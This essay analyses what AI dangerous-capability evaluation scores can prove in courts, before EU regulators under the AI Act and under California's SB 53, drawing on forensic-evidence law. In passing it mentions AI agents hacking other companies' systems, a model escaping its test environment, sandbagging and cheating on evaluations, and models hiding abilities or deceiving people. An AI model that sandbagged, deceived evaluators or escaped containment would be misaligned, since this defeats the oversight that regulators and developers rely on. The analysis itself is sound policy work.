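In a hiring case, the court decides whether an employer may use a test. When someone offers a test result to prove a fact, the judge first has to decide whether the jury should hear it. American judges developed the rules for this mainly in injury lawsuits involving medical and engineering experts, and in criminal trials involving forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison.

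### From general acceptance to scientific validity

In 1923 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the exclusion of an early blood-pressure lie detector test that James Frye had offered in his defence against a murder charge. The ruling, *Frye v. United States*, required a scientific technique to have gained "general acceptance" in its field. This rule is easy to apply, but it lets practitioners judge their own methods. Nearly all fingerprint examiners, for example, accept fingerprint comparison.

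In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), a case about whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects, the Supreme Court replaced this rule in federal courts. It held that a judge must check whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and fits the question in the case. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the technique, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, what standards control its use, and whether the field accepts it. To explain fit, the Court said that the phase of the moon can help prove that a certain night was dark but not, without further evidence, that someone behaved irrationally that night. Kane similarly argues that a test score can support one conclusion but not another without further evidence.

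In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumours after massive injected doses, though he was an adult with far less exposure. The Supreme Court held that a judge may exclude an expert's opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data.

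*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to all experts, including engineers. The expert had examined a burst tyre and concluded that it was defective because he did not find at least two of four signs that the owner had misused it. The Court accepted that inspecting a tyre can be a sound method in general. But it doubted that this expert could draw his conclusion about this badly worn tyre, and it found no evidence that other experts used his two-sign rule.

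Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now requires expert testimony to help the jury, rest on sufficient facts and use reliable methods. Since 1 December 2023, the rule has also stated that the party offering the expert must show it is "more likely than not" that the testimony qualifies, and that the opinion must reflect a reliable application of the methods to the case (Carlton Fields, *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023*). Many courts had been leaving these questions to the jury (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the official note to the amendment, forensic experts should not claim absolute certainty when their method is subjective (JD Supra, *Rule 702 Has Been Amended to Clarify*).

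States choose their own rules, and most now follow *Daubert* or a similar rule. California courts, which would normally hear a state lawsuit under SB 53, still require a new scientific technique to be generally accepted. Under *People v. Kelly* (1976), the expert must also have followed correct procedures in the particular case, and since 2012 judges have had to exclude speculative expert opinion.

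### The stalled rule on AI evidence

Rule 702 clearly covers an expert who relies on AI. It may not cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but knows nothing about how it works. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the Rule 702 requirements to such output.

Proposed Rule 707, which has not become law, drew more than 70 written comments, and many commenters thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the US Justice Department predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". In May 2026 the committee rewrote the draft to cover only artificial intelligence and to require an expert except in exceptional circumstances, but it did not send the new version forward. Baker Botts' *Existing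 Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panellists at the committee's Boston meeting on 15 October struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

The draft note that accompanies the rewritten rule is still a useful list of what federal rule-makers think a judge should ask about an AI system: whether anyone has validated it in circumstances similar to the case, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to it. Under Furman's draft, if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for that.

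### Foundational validity and validity as applied

In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) reviewed forensic methods that compare features, such as fingerprints and marks on bullets, and distinguished two kinds of validity. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the examiner in the case can use the method reliably, did so, and does not overstate what the result proves.

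For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, the council wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give many examiners samples whose source the researchers know and count the mistakes. Based on two such studies, one by the FBI and one by the Miami-Dade police, the council found that fingerprint comparison had foundational validity, but with a false-positive rate higher than many jurors would expect. It found only one suitable study of firearms comparison, by the Ames Laboratory, and concluded that the method fell short of foundational validity. The table counts firm answers about samples that came from different sources.

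| Study | Wrongly declared a match | Rate | Upper 95% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, fingerprints | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
| Miami-Dade, fingerprints | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without probable clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |
| Ames, cartridge cases | 22 of 1,443 | 1 in 66 | 1 in 46 |

The Ames error rate depends on how one counts "inconclusive" answers, much as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR counted cheating. Examiners gave 735 inconclusive answers about cartridge cases from different guns, and the council left them out. Including them in the total lowers the rate to about 1 in 99, while treating them as mistakes raises it to 35%.

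Study design mattered even more. Earlier firearm studies had found error rates of around 1 in 5,000, but many of them always included the right gun among the choices, so an examiner could identify it by elimination.

The National District Attorneys Association called the report "scientifically irresponsible", and firearm examiners complained that the council had disregarded decades of their research. In 2021 the Justice Department rejected the claim that only one kind of study could establish validity. A more specific objection was that laboratories have a second examiner check each match. In the FBI study no two examiners made the same false match, so a second examiner would probably have caught the errors, at least if they did not know the first examiner's answer.

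Later studies partly addressed the council's concerns. An FBI and Ames study of 173 firearm examiners, published in 2023, found false-match rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, although including inconclusive answers in the total lowered these rates. In a companion study, two examiners judging the same samples from different guns reached the same conclusion only a little over a third of the time, mostly because one gave a firm answer and the other did not. A 2025 fingerprint study of 156 examiners found a false-match rate of 0.2%, and one examiner made most of the errors. An average rate may therefore be a poor guide to the accuracy of the examiner in a given case.

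Most courts kept admitting both kinds of testimony, but some limited what experts could say. In *Abruquah v. State* (2023), Maryland's highest court ruled, four to three, that a firearms examiner should not have testified without qualification that bullets came from the defendant's gun, because the studies supported saying only that the marks were consistent with that gun. The report also influenced the federal rules. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the rules committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, recalls that Eric Lander of PCAST asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in Rule 702 as an excuse to write a long note on forensic reliability. Capra refused, but the report convinced him that something had to change.

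### New Jersey's breath-testing machine

Police in New Jersey measure drivers' blood alcohol with a machine called the Alcotest. When drivers challenged it in *State v. Chun* (2008), the state's highest court had outside experts examine its source code. They found a programming error that could produce a wrong result in the rare cases that needed a third breath sample. The court held that the machine was reliable enough to use, subject to corrections, and required the state to give defendants the machine's calibration records. It also found that many women over 60 could not blow as much air as the machine required, so police could mistake inability for refusal. An evaluator can make the opposite mistake in a capability test by recording a model's refusal as inability.

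In *State v. Cassidy* (2018) the same court considered how police had used the machine. A sergeant who calibrated several of them had allegedly skipped a check with a certified thermometer. The court ruled that results from machines calibrated without the check were inadmissible, even though *Chun* had settled the machine's foundational validity. The ruling affected more than 20,000 tests.

Courts disagree about whether defendants can inspect the code of forensic software. In 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the maker of TrueAllele, a program that calculates how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a suspect, to show its code to a defence expert under a protective order. To protect the company's trade secrets, a California appeals court had refused a similar request in 2015. The dispute will recur with AI tools, whose makers are often reluctant to disclose error rates, training data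 and validation studies (National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026)).

### Questions for a capability score

No court appears to have decided whether a dangerous-capability score is admissible, so the analysis below applies existing rules by analogy and is not settled law.

Evaluators can estimate how much a score varies between runs and how often their graders disagree. They cannot give the error rate that matters most to a developer relying on a low score, which is how often a model with the dangerous capability passes the test. The FBI could measure fingerprint examiners' errors by giving them prints whose source it knew. Evaluators would similarly need models known to have the capability. The test would have to flag 59 out of 59 such models to show, with 95% confidence, that its false-pass rate was below 5%.

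Researchers could run a version of this study on harmless skills by hiding a known ability in some models and asking evaluators to find it. The sandbagging exercise by Taylor and colleagues was close to this, but it used five models, too few to estimate an error rate, and tested only one cause of false passes.

**Testing by others.** Developers can point to tests of frontier models by AISI, METR and Irregular, but a judge would still ask how independent the testers were. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report on GPT-5.6 Sol. The opposing party would also want its own expert to run the test on the same version of the model, preferably one with reduced refusals. A developer could reasonably object to giving an opponent such a model. The protective order in the TrueAllele case suggests a compromise in which the expert works on the developer's premises under a duty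 of confidentiality.

Courts may also require experts to disclose their prompts. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell Oil*, a federal magistrate judge ordered the disclosure of prompts an expert had given an AI tool, treating them as part of her method, though the order is on hold while a district judge reviews it (Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026)). The argument for disclosure is at least as strong when the expert used prompts to measure a model.

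**Standards for running the test.** STREAM, the NAAIMES guidance and the EU Code all let the evaluator choose the prompts, tools and token budget for a particular test, so two evaluators could follow all three documents and get different scores. A developer can reduce this problem by writing its own protocol before the test and following it.

Courts also ask whether the tester followed the method's procedures in the case at hand. Current evaluations can meet this requirement better than the others, because software can log every prompt, tool call and reply. The developer's expert should be able to show that the tools worked, that the model did not refuse, that the token limit did not cut it off and that the tested version matches the one in the lawsuit. A single broken tool could make a run's score inadmissible, as a missing thermometer check did with New Jersey's breath tests.

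### An expert who says the model "lacks" the capability

Suppose a developer's expert plans to testify that a model "lacks" the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The model scored 45% on 50 troubleshooting questions, below the developer's 50% cut-off, and three virologists who questioned it for a week found its advice unhelpful.

The judge could accept all of this evidence and still exclude the conclusion. The data cover written questions and three experts' impressions, while the opinion covers everything a novice might get from the model over months. To close that gap, the expert would need evidence that a model must pass these questions to be dangerous, or a measured false-pass rate. The experts in Joiner had a similar gap to close between studies of mice and their conclusion about a man's cancer.

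Rule 702 applies the "more likely than not" standard to the reliability of the expert's method and its application, so a conclusion that is probably true for other reasons does not satisfy it. The developer therefore can't meet the standard just by showing that a passing model probably lacks the capability. Under the rates assumed earlier, where 20 of every 100 similar models are dangerous, a passing model lacks the capability 92% of the time, but an expert who ran no test and said that every model lacks it would be right 80% of the time.

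A judge could follow *Abruquah* and limit the expert's testimony. The expert might then say that evaluators did not find the ability with the prompts, tools and budget they used, that the score is consistent with the model lacking it, and what the margin of error is. Testimony that a model lacks the ability would be easier to defend if the model had failed a test that any useful adviser would pass, but today's frontier models pass such tests.

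The rule puts the same burden on an opponent who offers a high score, though the opponent can often meet it more easily. If AISI's logs show a model taking over a simulated network, an expert can readily say that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it is inside them. The expert would need more support to say that it could have broken into a particular well-defended hospital.

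Some judges would probably admit the word "lacks" anyway. *Daubert* calls cross-examination and contrary evidence the usual remedies for shaky but admissible testimony, and fingerprint and firearm experts kept testifying after 2016. Rule 702 also allows the developer to present the virologists as witnesses relying on experience, but an official note of 2000, which Furman quotes, requires such witnesses to explain how their experience leads to their conclusion. A doctor who rules out appendicitis will often find out within days if the diagnosis was wrong. The virologists have had no comparable feedback on the models they judged harmless, so a judge would have reason to ask whether their experience has taught them to tell a safe model from a dangerous one.

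## What a pass proves to a regulator

A regulator decides whether a developer has met its legal duties, so what a low score proves depends on the duty. California mainly requires developers to follow their own frameworks and describe their risks truthfully. The EU also requires them to assess and reduce those risks, so a developer there could follow its framework fully and still break the law.

### Following the Code and complying with the Act

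According to the objectives in the European Commission's text of the EU Code, adherence to the Code "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the AI Act. However, Article 55(2) of the Act, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, allows providers to rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists.

Harmonised standards carry more legal weight than the Code. European standards bodies write them, and if the Commission finds that a standard accurately reflects the law, it publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that complies with the standard then gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers, so the AI Office must treat it as compliant with them unless there is evidence that it is not. A signatory to the Code can only offer evidence of compliance,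 which the Office may find inadequate. Article 55(2) gives the presumption only for harmonised standards, although CSET describes the Code as offering it too.

A presumption could make it harder to question a poor test. Suppose a harmonised standard specified a particular set of biology questions with a cut-off of 60%. A provider whose model scored 45% would be presumed to comply, and to rebut this the Office would need evidence that the questions missed the hazard. Critics would have to make their case while the standards body was still writing the standard. A standard that covered only record-keeping would not extend the presumption to the choice of test.

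The Code requires signatories to assess whether the processes in their framework are appropriate for the risks and whether they have followed them. They must do this at least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if they have reasonable grounds to think that the processes are inappropriate or that they have not followed them. A serious incident or near miss involving their own models or similar ones counts as such grounds if it probably means that one of their models poses an unacceptable risk. A company that passed its own tests in June may therefore have to reconsider them in July because of an accident involving a competitor's model.

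### From a request for information to a fine

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). It normally starts with a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the request's legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company for ignoring it, as Euractiv reports in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

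The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, either to check compliance when the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after an alert from its Scientific Panel (European Commission, *Article 92*, online edition). The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, and their work includes evaluation methods (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026).

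A provider could send the Office thousands of pages about a test that does not measure the hazard. The Office could reasonably call that information insufficient because it would not show whether the provider had assessed the risk. On this reading, doubts about construct validity are enough to justify an official test.

The European Commission's testers can ask for far more access than outside evaluators usually get. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request the model's parameters, its hosting infrastructure and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during use. The provider must not impose technical constraints that materially impede the evaluation. With this access, testers could look for hidden abilities by fine-tuning the model or by suppressing internal patterns associated with being tested. The Commission may also make the provider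 switch off logs of the Commission's access, which would help keep official test questions from the developer.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the work, but it must consider their ties to providers, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. For example, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement with OpenAI. The Commission would have to weigh that relationship before appointing METR, but the relationship would not automatically disqualify METR under the regulation.

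Before August, the Commission depended on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos had produced no agreement on access.

If an official evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission require the provider to reduce that risk. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, or make a provider's own commitments binding. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures before opening proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a prima facie breach (one apparent on a first look at the evidence). A provider's low score would be a weak defence if the Commission's testers had seen the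 model succeed.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent breach. A false pass does not by itself prove negligence, but a provider that ignored obvious refusals in its test records would have trouble defending the result.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) also gives a five-year limit on imposing penalties. A provider cannot treat a case closed without a fine as lasting clearance, because the Commission can reopen the case if the decision rested on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

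### The first requests, August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late for the first requests, which news outlets had reported by the 26th.

A Commission spokesman quoted in Borak (2026), *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received information requests from the EU. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, later said that about 10 companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety and about 20 received questions on copyright. She also confirmed that OpenAI,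 Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

The Commission's safety questions covered how much access developers give external evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, how they monitor models after release and how they protect them from theft. The Commission also sent guidance on how to carry out an external evaluation because, Virkkunen said, assessing such advanced models takes expertise and enough time. Access and time affect whether a low score is believable, but in the questions she described publicly, the Commission doesn't ask companies to show that their tests measure the hazard.

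OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their models' breaches of other companies' systems before the news became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents had occurred, which were in Europe and which models were responsible. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen explained that the Commission had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A regulator that relies on developers' reports will therefore miss anything the developers did not notice.

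Virkkunen said on 9 November that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations, whereas Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* calls the requests themselves an investigation. When she spoke, the Office was still analysing the answers to its August questions.

The companies may dispute whether the Act covers the breaches, since some lawyers think it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told reporters that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act does apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Code goes further, because its signatories recognise that they should also assess risks during development. The Commission may therefore find it easier to hold a company to its Code commitments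 than to prove that the Act covered an unreleased model.

Virkkunen has also said that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. The Code, however, allows a signatory to release a highly capable model if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. If officials treated every frank report of highly dangerous capabilities as a reason to keep a model off the market, developers would have a stronger incentive to choose tests that their models pass.

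### What California can punish

SB 53 does not give California the Commission's power to test a model and order changes. Under section 22757.12, the state can ask whether a large developer followed its published framework and whether it made materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance. A developer that runs a poor test but reports it honestly may violate neither rule.

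Suppose a developer commits in its framework to give each new model 50 multiple-choice questions on laboratory troubleshooting, and to add safeguards if the model scores 50% or more. Because the questions are badly chosen, a model that could help a novice make a weapon scores 45%. The developer adds no safeguards and publishes the result. It has kept its commitment and reported the score accurately. Its legal exposure depends on what else it publishes.

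| Published statement | What would make it false or misleading | Effect of a poor test |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 45% on our 50 questions | A wrong calculation, or hidden runs with much higher scores | None, if the report is complete |
| Our framework required no safeguards at this score | A framework that required safeguards anyway | None, unless the framework promised a sound test |
| The model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon | Evidence that it can | The claim may be false, but the exception for reasonable statements may apply |

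The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness. In a California case, construct validity is most likely to matter in deciding whether the developer was reasonable. The state could point to research showing that such questions predict little about how much a model would help someone in a laboratory, or to an internal email warning that the model had refused half of them. A developer that knew of neither would have a better defence.

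The exception applies only to the rule on misleading statements. A large developer that fails to follow its own framework cannot rely on the exception, even if the mistake was honest, so developers have one more reason to keep their frameworks vague.

Frameworks can also make test quality a legal matter. A developer must describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If it promises to follow a published standard on measurement error and then reports one run of 20 tasks, the state could sue over the broken promise without proving that the model was dangerous.

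The state may be able to obtain more evidence than the public sees. A developer can redact published documents to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must keep the unredacted information for five years. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, every three months unless it specifies another reasonable schedule.

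Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company with billions in revenue, the publicity may cost more than the penalty. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In SB 53's second month, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. Nolan (2026) reports both sides in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had classed the model as High in cybersecurity, and the group read the framework as requiring, at that level, protections against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities.

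OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said the model's safety report had clarified that the extra protections were meant to apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the framework did not look ambiguous to him.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the case depends on a passing evaluation result. The company said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy evaluations and that its internal experts agreed, but it had also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Such a lead is a reason to doubt that a stronger successor falls clearly short of the threshold, though it does not show that a model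 has reached it. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as able to take on long-running tasks involving research and tool use, but "long-running" could mean hours instead of the extended independence the framework refers to.

OpenAI seems to have handled uncertainty differently in biology and autonomy. In 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology because it could not rule out the capability. In 2026 it concluded that safeguards for autonomy were unnecessary because the capability had not been demonstrated. If it had applied the biology standard to autonomy, the same evidence could have required safeguards.

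The wording of a framework also determines who bears the risk of a false pass. If a framework requires safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy, a developer that wrongly concludes its model lacks this capability breaks its promise. If the framework requires safeguards only when the developer finds the capability, the same mistake breaks no promise, provided the developer followed the process it promised for reaching that conclusion.

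OpenAI had to publish a revised framework within 30 days if its safety report changed the existing rule, but had nothing more to publish if the report only explained it. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not confirm or deny any investigation, so the episode did not settle how an enforcer would read the text.

### What an outside auditor could check

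An auditor could have compared the system card with the framework before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. But SB 53's framework section only requires developers to disclose how they use third parties, and does not require an outside audit. The EU Code generally requires independent external evaluation unless an exemption applies, and the European Commission has been developing requirements for these evaluators' independence and qualifications.

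A procedural audit would be the easiest kind to carry out. An auditor could use the developer's logs to confirm that the developer ran the promised tests on the right version of the model, included every run and calculated the score correctly. The auditor could also rerun a random sample of tasks. A careful accountant with some technical help could do much of this, and it would catch serious errors.

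Auditing a test's validity requires people who understand the hazard. For a biology test, they would ask whether the questions cover the stages at which novices fail, whether the prompts match what someone misusing the model could write, and why the cut-off is 50% instead of 40%. They might conclude that the developer followed its procedure perfectly but learned little. Even without data on real attacks, they could require the developer to state and defend each assumption, as Barnett and Thiergart propose.

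Auditors have reasons to prefer checking procedure to judging validity. They can defend a finding that a developer ran 50 tasks by pointing to 50 records, while a finding that the tasks represent the hazard may lead to a dispute with the client or a lawsuit if it proves wrong. If the law requires only an audit of "compliance with the framework", an auditor can stop at procedure even when the framework's tests are poor. A legislature that wants validity checked would have to require it expressly, set qualifications for the people who check it and give them enough access.

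It would also have to decide whether a favourable finding is ordinary evidence, creates a presumption of compliance or protects the developer from a penalty. After a good procedural audit, it would be reasonable to presume that the developer followed its procedure, but not that the model lacked a dangerous capability, because the auditor never examined that question. Neither Article 55(2) nor SB 53's framework section gives a favourable outside assessment automatic legal effect. A developer in California could still cite one to show that its statements were reasonable, especially if the assessor had chosen the methods and published any doubts.

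### Process, reasonableness and safety

Suppose a developer tests a model in March, records a score below its cut-off and publishes a statement that the model is unlikely to help novices make weapons. In October, an enforcer reviews the file because someone has misused the model.

The March score and its logs can prove that the developer followed its process, regardless of the misuse in October. In California, this proof may fully rebut a claim that the developer broke its framework. In the EU, it is only a partial defense, because the Commission can still find that the process was inadequate for the risk.

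The enforcer has to judge whether the March statement was reasonable by what the developer knew or could have found out in March. A careful test with a stated margin of error would help the developer, even if the conclusion was wrong. If an outside team showed in May that a better prompt raised the score well above the cut-off, the March statement could still be defensible, but repeating it in June would not be. An enforcer judging OpenAI's August rating of GPT-5.6 Sol would likewise have to consider the Hugging Face breach and the unfinished investigation into it.

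The March score is weak evidence of whether the model is safe in October. Users may have found better tools by then, and the misuse may be direct evidence of an ability the test missed. The Commission can run a new test to find out. California's Attorney General can investigate what the developer promised and published, but a model's danger is not by itself a violation of SB 53.

Uncertainty also affects developers differently in the EU and California. An EU provider has to demonstrate compliance, so gaps in its evidence can count against it, although the Commission must establish a breach before imposing a fine. In California, the state has to prove that the developer broke a promise or misled the public. If nobody can tell whether a low score came from a safe model or a bad test, the EU provider may have to do more work, while the California developer will probably win.

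## What a pass or a fail proves in a civil lawsuit

People harmed by an AI model can sue its developer even if no regulator has found a breach. The court judges the developer by general standards of care and product safety instead of by the developer's own framework, so a developer that kept every promise under SB 53 can still lose. In an American negligence claim, the plaintiff must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused the damage.

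### Compliance, custom and broken statutes

Obeying the law is evidence of reasonable care. But a defendant who complied with a statute or regulation may still be negligent if a reasonable person would have done more, according to section 288C of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law.

Courts treat industry custom the same way. In the leading case, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost two coal barges in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs had no radio receivers, which would have given their crews storm warnings in time to shelter. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held the tugs' owner liable even though tug owners had not generally adopted receivers. Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence usually is common prudence, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices (quoted in Go Syfert's *The Tj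 Hooper*). Similarly, if every developer ran cyber tests with budgets far smaller than a criminal could afford, a court could find them all careless.

A defendant can sometimes win a lawsuit because it complied with a standard. Primerus (2017), a law-firm magazine, cites *Norris v. Excel Industries* (2015), in which a federal court in Virginia ruled for the defendant without a trial because the company had met a standard of the American National Standards Institute. An AI developer would have more trouble winning this way, because the published guidance on capability evaluation covers method and reporting but leaves the choice of test and cut-off to the developer.

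Breaking a statute hurts a defendant more than obeying one helps. Under section 14 of the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), someone who violates a statute without an excuse is negligent if the statute aims to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. Lawyers call this negligence per se. The California Supreme Court has added that a statute does not qualify if it protects the community at large rather than a particular class of people. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals also looks for some sign that the legislature meant the statute to support civil liability.

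A victim would therefore struggle to use SB 53 this way. The statute targets catastrophes, protects the public in general, and leaves enforcement of its penalties to the Attorney General. A court could still admit a developer's broken promise as ordinary evidence that it knew of a precaution and thought it practical. The Restatement also excuses a defendant who took reasonable care in trying to comply, which might help a developer that tested carefully but got a false pass.

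### Defective products in the United States

In a product liability case, the plaintiff argues that the product was defective, and for some claims it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. Under section 4 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. Compliance is only evidence that the product is not defective. According to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, critics urged legislatures and courts to give compliance more weight, but the Restatement's drafters declined and largely followed existing cases.

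Section 4 barely applies here, since no American regulation sets a score that a model must stay below. Courts also have not settled whether a model counts as a product. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) described the theories in one early suit against OpenAI as novel.

### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), defines software as a product. According to a notice from DataGuidance, a regulatory research service, recital 13 treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The date in the original text was 9 December, until a correction in May 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive.

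Only individuals can claim compensation, which covers death, injury, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of private data. A company that loses millions in a cyberattack has to rely on national law.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable use, and it can also consider the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. For a model on the developer's own servers, that period may extend long after the release tests.

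Victims rarely know what a developer's tests found, so the directive lets them ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once they have presented enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective.

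The same presumption applies if the product obviously malfunctioned or broke mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of harm. A claimant could argue that Article 55 of the AI Act sets such requirements. A developer could reply that Article 55 requires companies to assess risks but does not set a level of safety that a model must meet. Breaking the Code alone should not trigger the presumption, because the Code is voluntary.

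If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link, the claimant only has to show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. The developer can rebut either presumption.

A developer also escapes liability if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow the defect to be discovered. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted "knowledge" in the older version of this defence to mean the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the industry usually did. A developer whose test missed an ability would therefore have to show that no accessible technique could have found it. For a hosted model, a technique published after release might defeat the defence too, because the directive also refers to knowledge while the product is under the manufacturer's control. Member states may keep existing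 laws that remove the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of product.

### A hospital attack

Suppose a developer's framework promises safeguards for any model that breaks into at least half of 50 practice networks. A new model scores 38%, and the developer releases it in June 2027 without the safeguards. In September a criminal group uses the model to attack a chain of hospitals. The attack destroys equipment, two patients are injured because staff can't open their records, and the total loss is $60 million.

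In the first scenario, the developer has good records of its evaluation. Its evaluators tested a version of the model with reduced refusals, allowed 50 million tokens per run, ran every task ten times and asked an outside team to repeat the test. The 95% interval was 28% to 48%, which excludes the cut-off.

The same score could also come with a poor file. In this hypothetical case, the evaluators allowed 2 million tokens and ran each task once. According to their notes, 14 of the 31 failed runs stopped at the token limit. Solving 6 of those 14 tasks would have brought the model to the cut-off. An engineer wrote that a larger budget would probably take the model past 50%, and a manager replied that the launch date was fixed.

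American law seldom imposes a duty to control a stranger's crimes, but it generally imposes a duty not to create unreasonable risks of physical harm, including by making a crime easier. The hospitals would argue that releasing the model created such a risk, and the developer would say that it sold a general-purpose tool. The score hardly matters to whether the developer owed a duty. Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses, so claims for the injured patients and destroyed equipment would be stronger than claims for the hospitals' lost revenue.

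**Breach.** In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand wrote the test of reasonable care as an inequality. A defendant should take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. At $10 a run, roughly the average cost that AISI and Irregular reported, rerunning the 14 cut-off tasks ten times each would cost about $1,400. The real burden is delay, which might cost $1 million.

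After reading the engineer's note, a jury might estimate a 50% chance that a fuller test would have revealed the ability, and a 5% chance that releasing such a model without safeguards leads to this loss. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.05 × $60 million, or $1.5 million, so the developer should have run the test. With the good file, the jury might estimate only a 5% chance that further testing would have revealed anything. The expected loss falls to $150,000, and stopping was reasonable.

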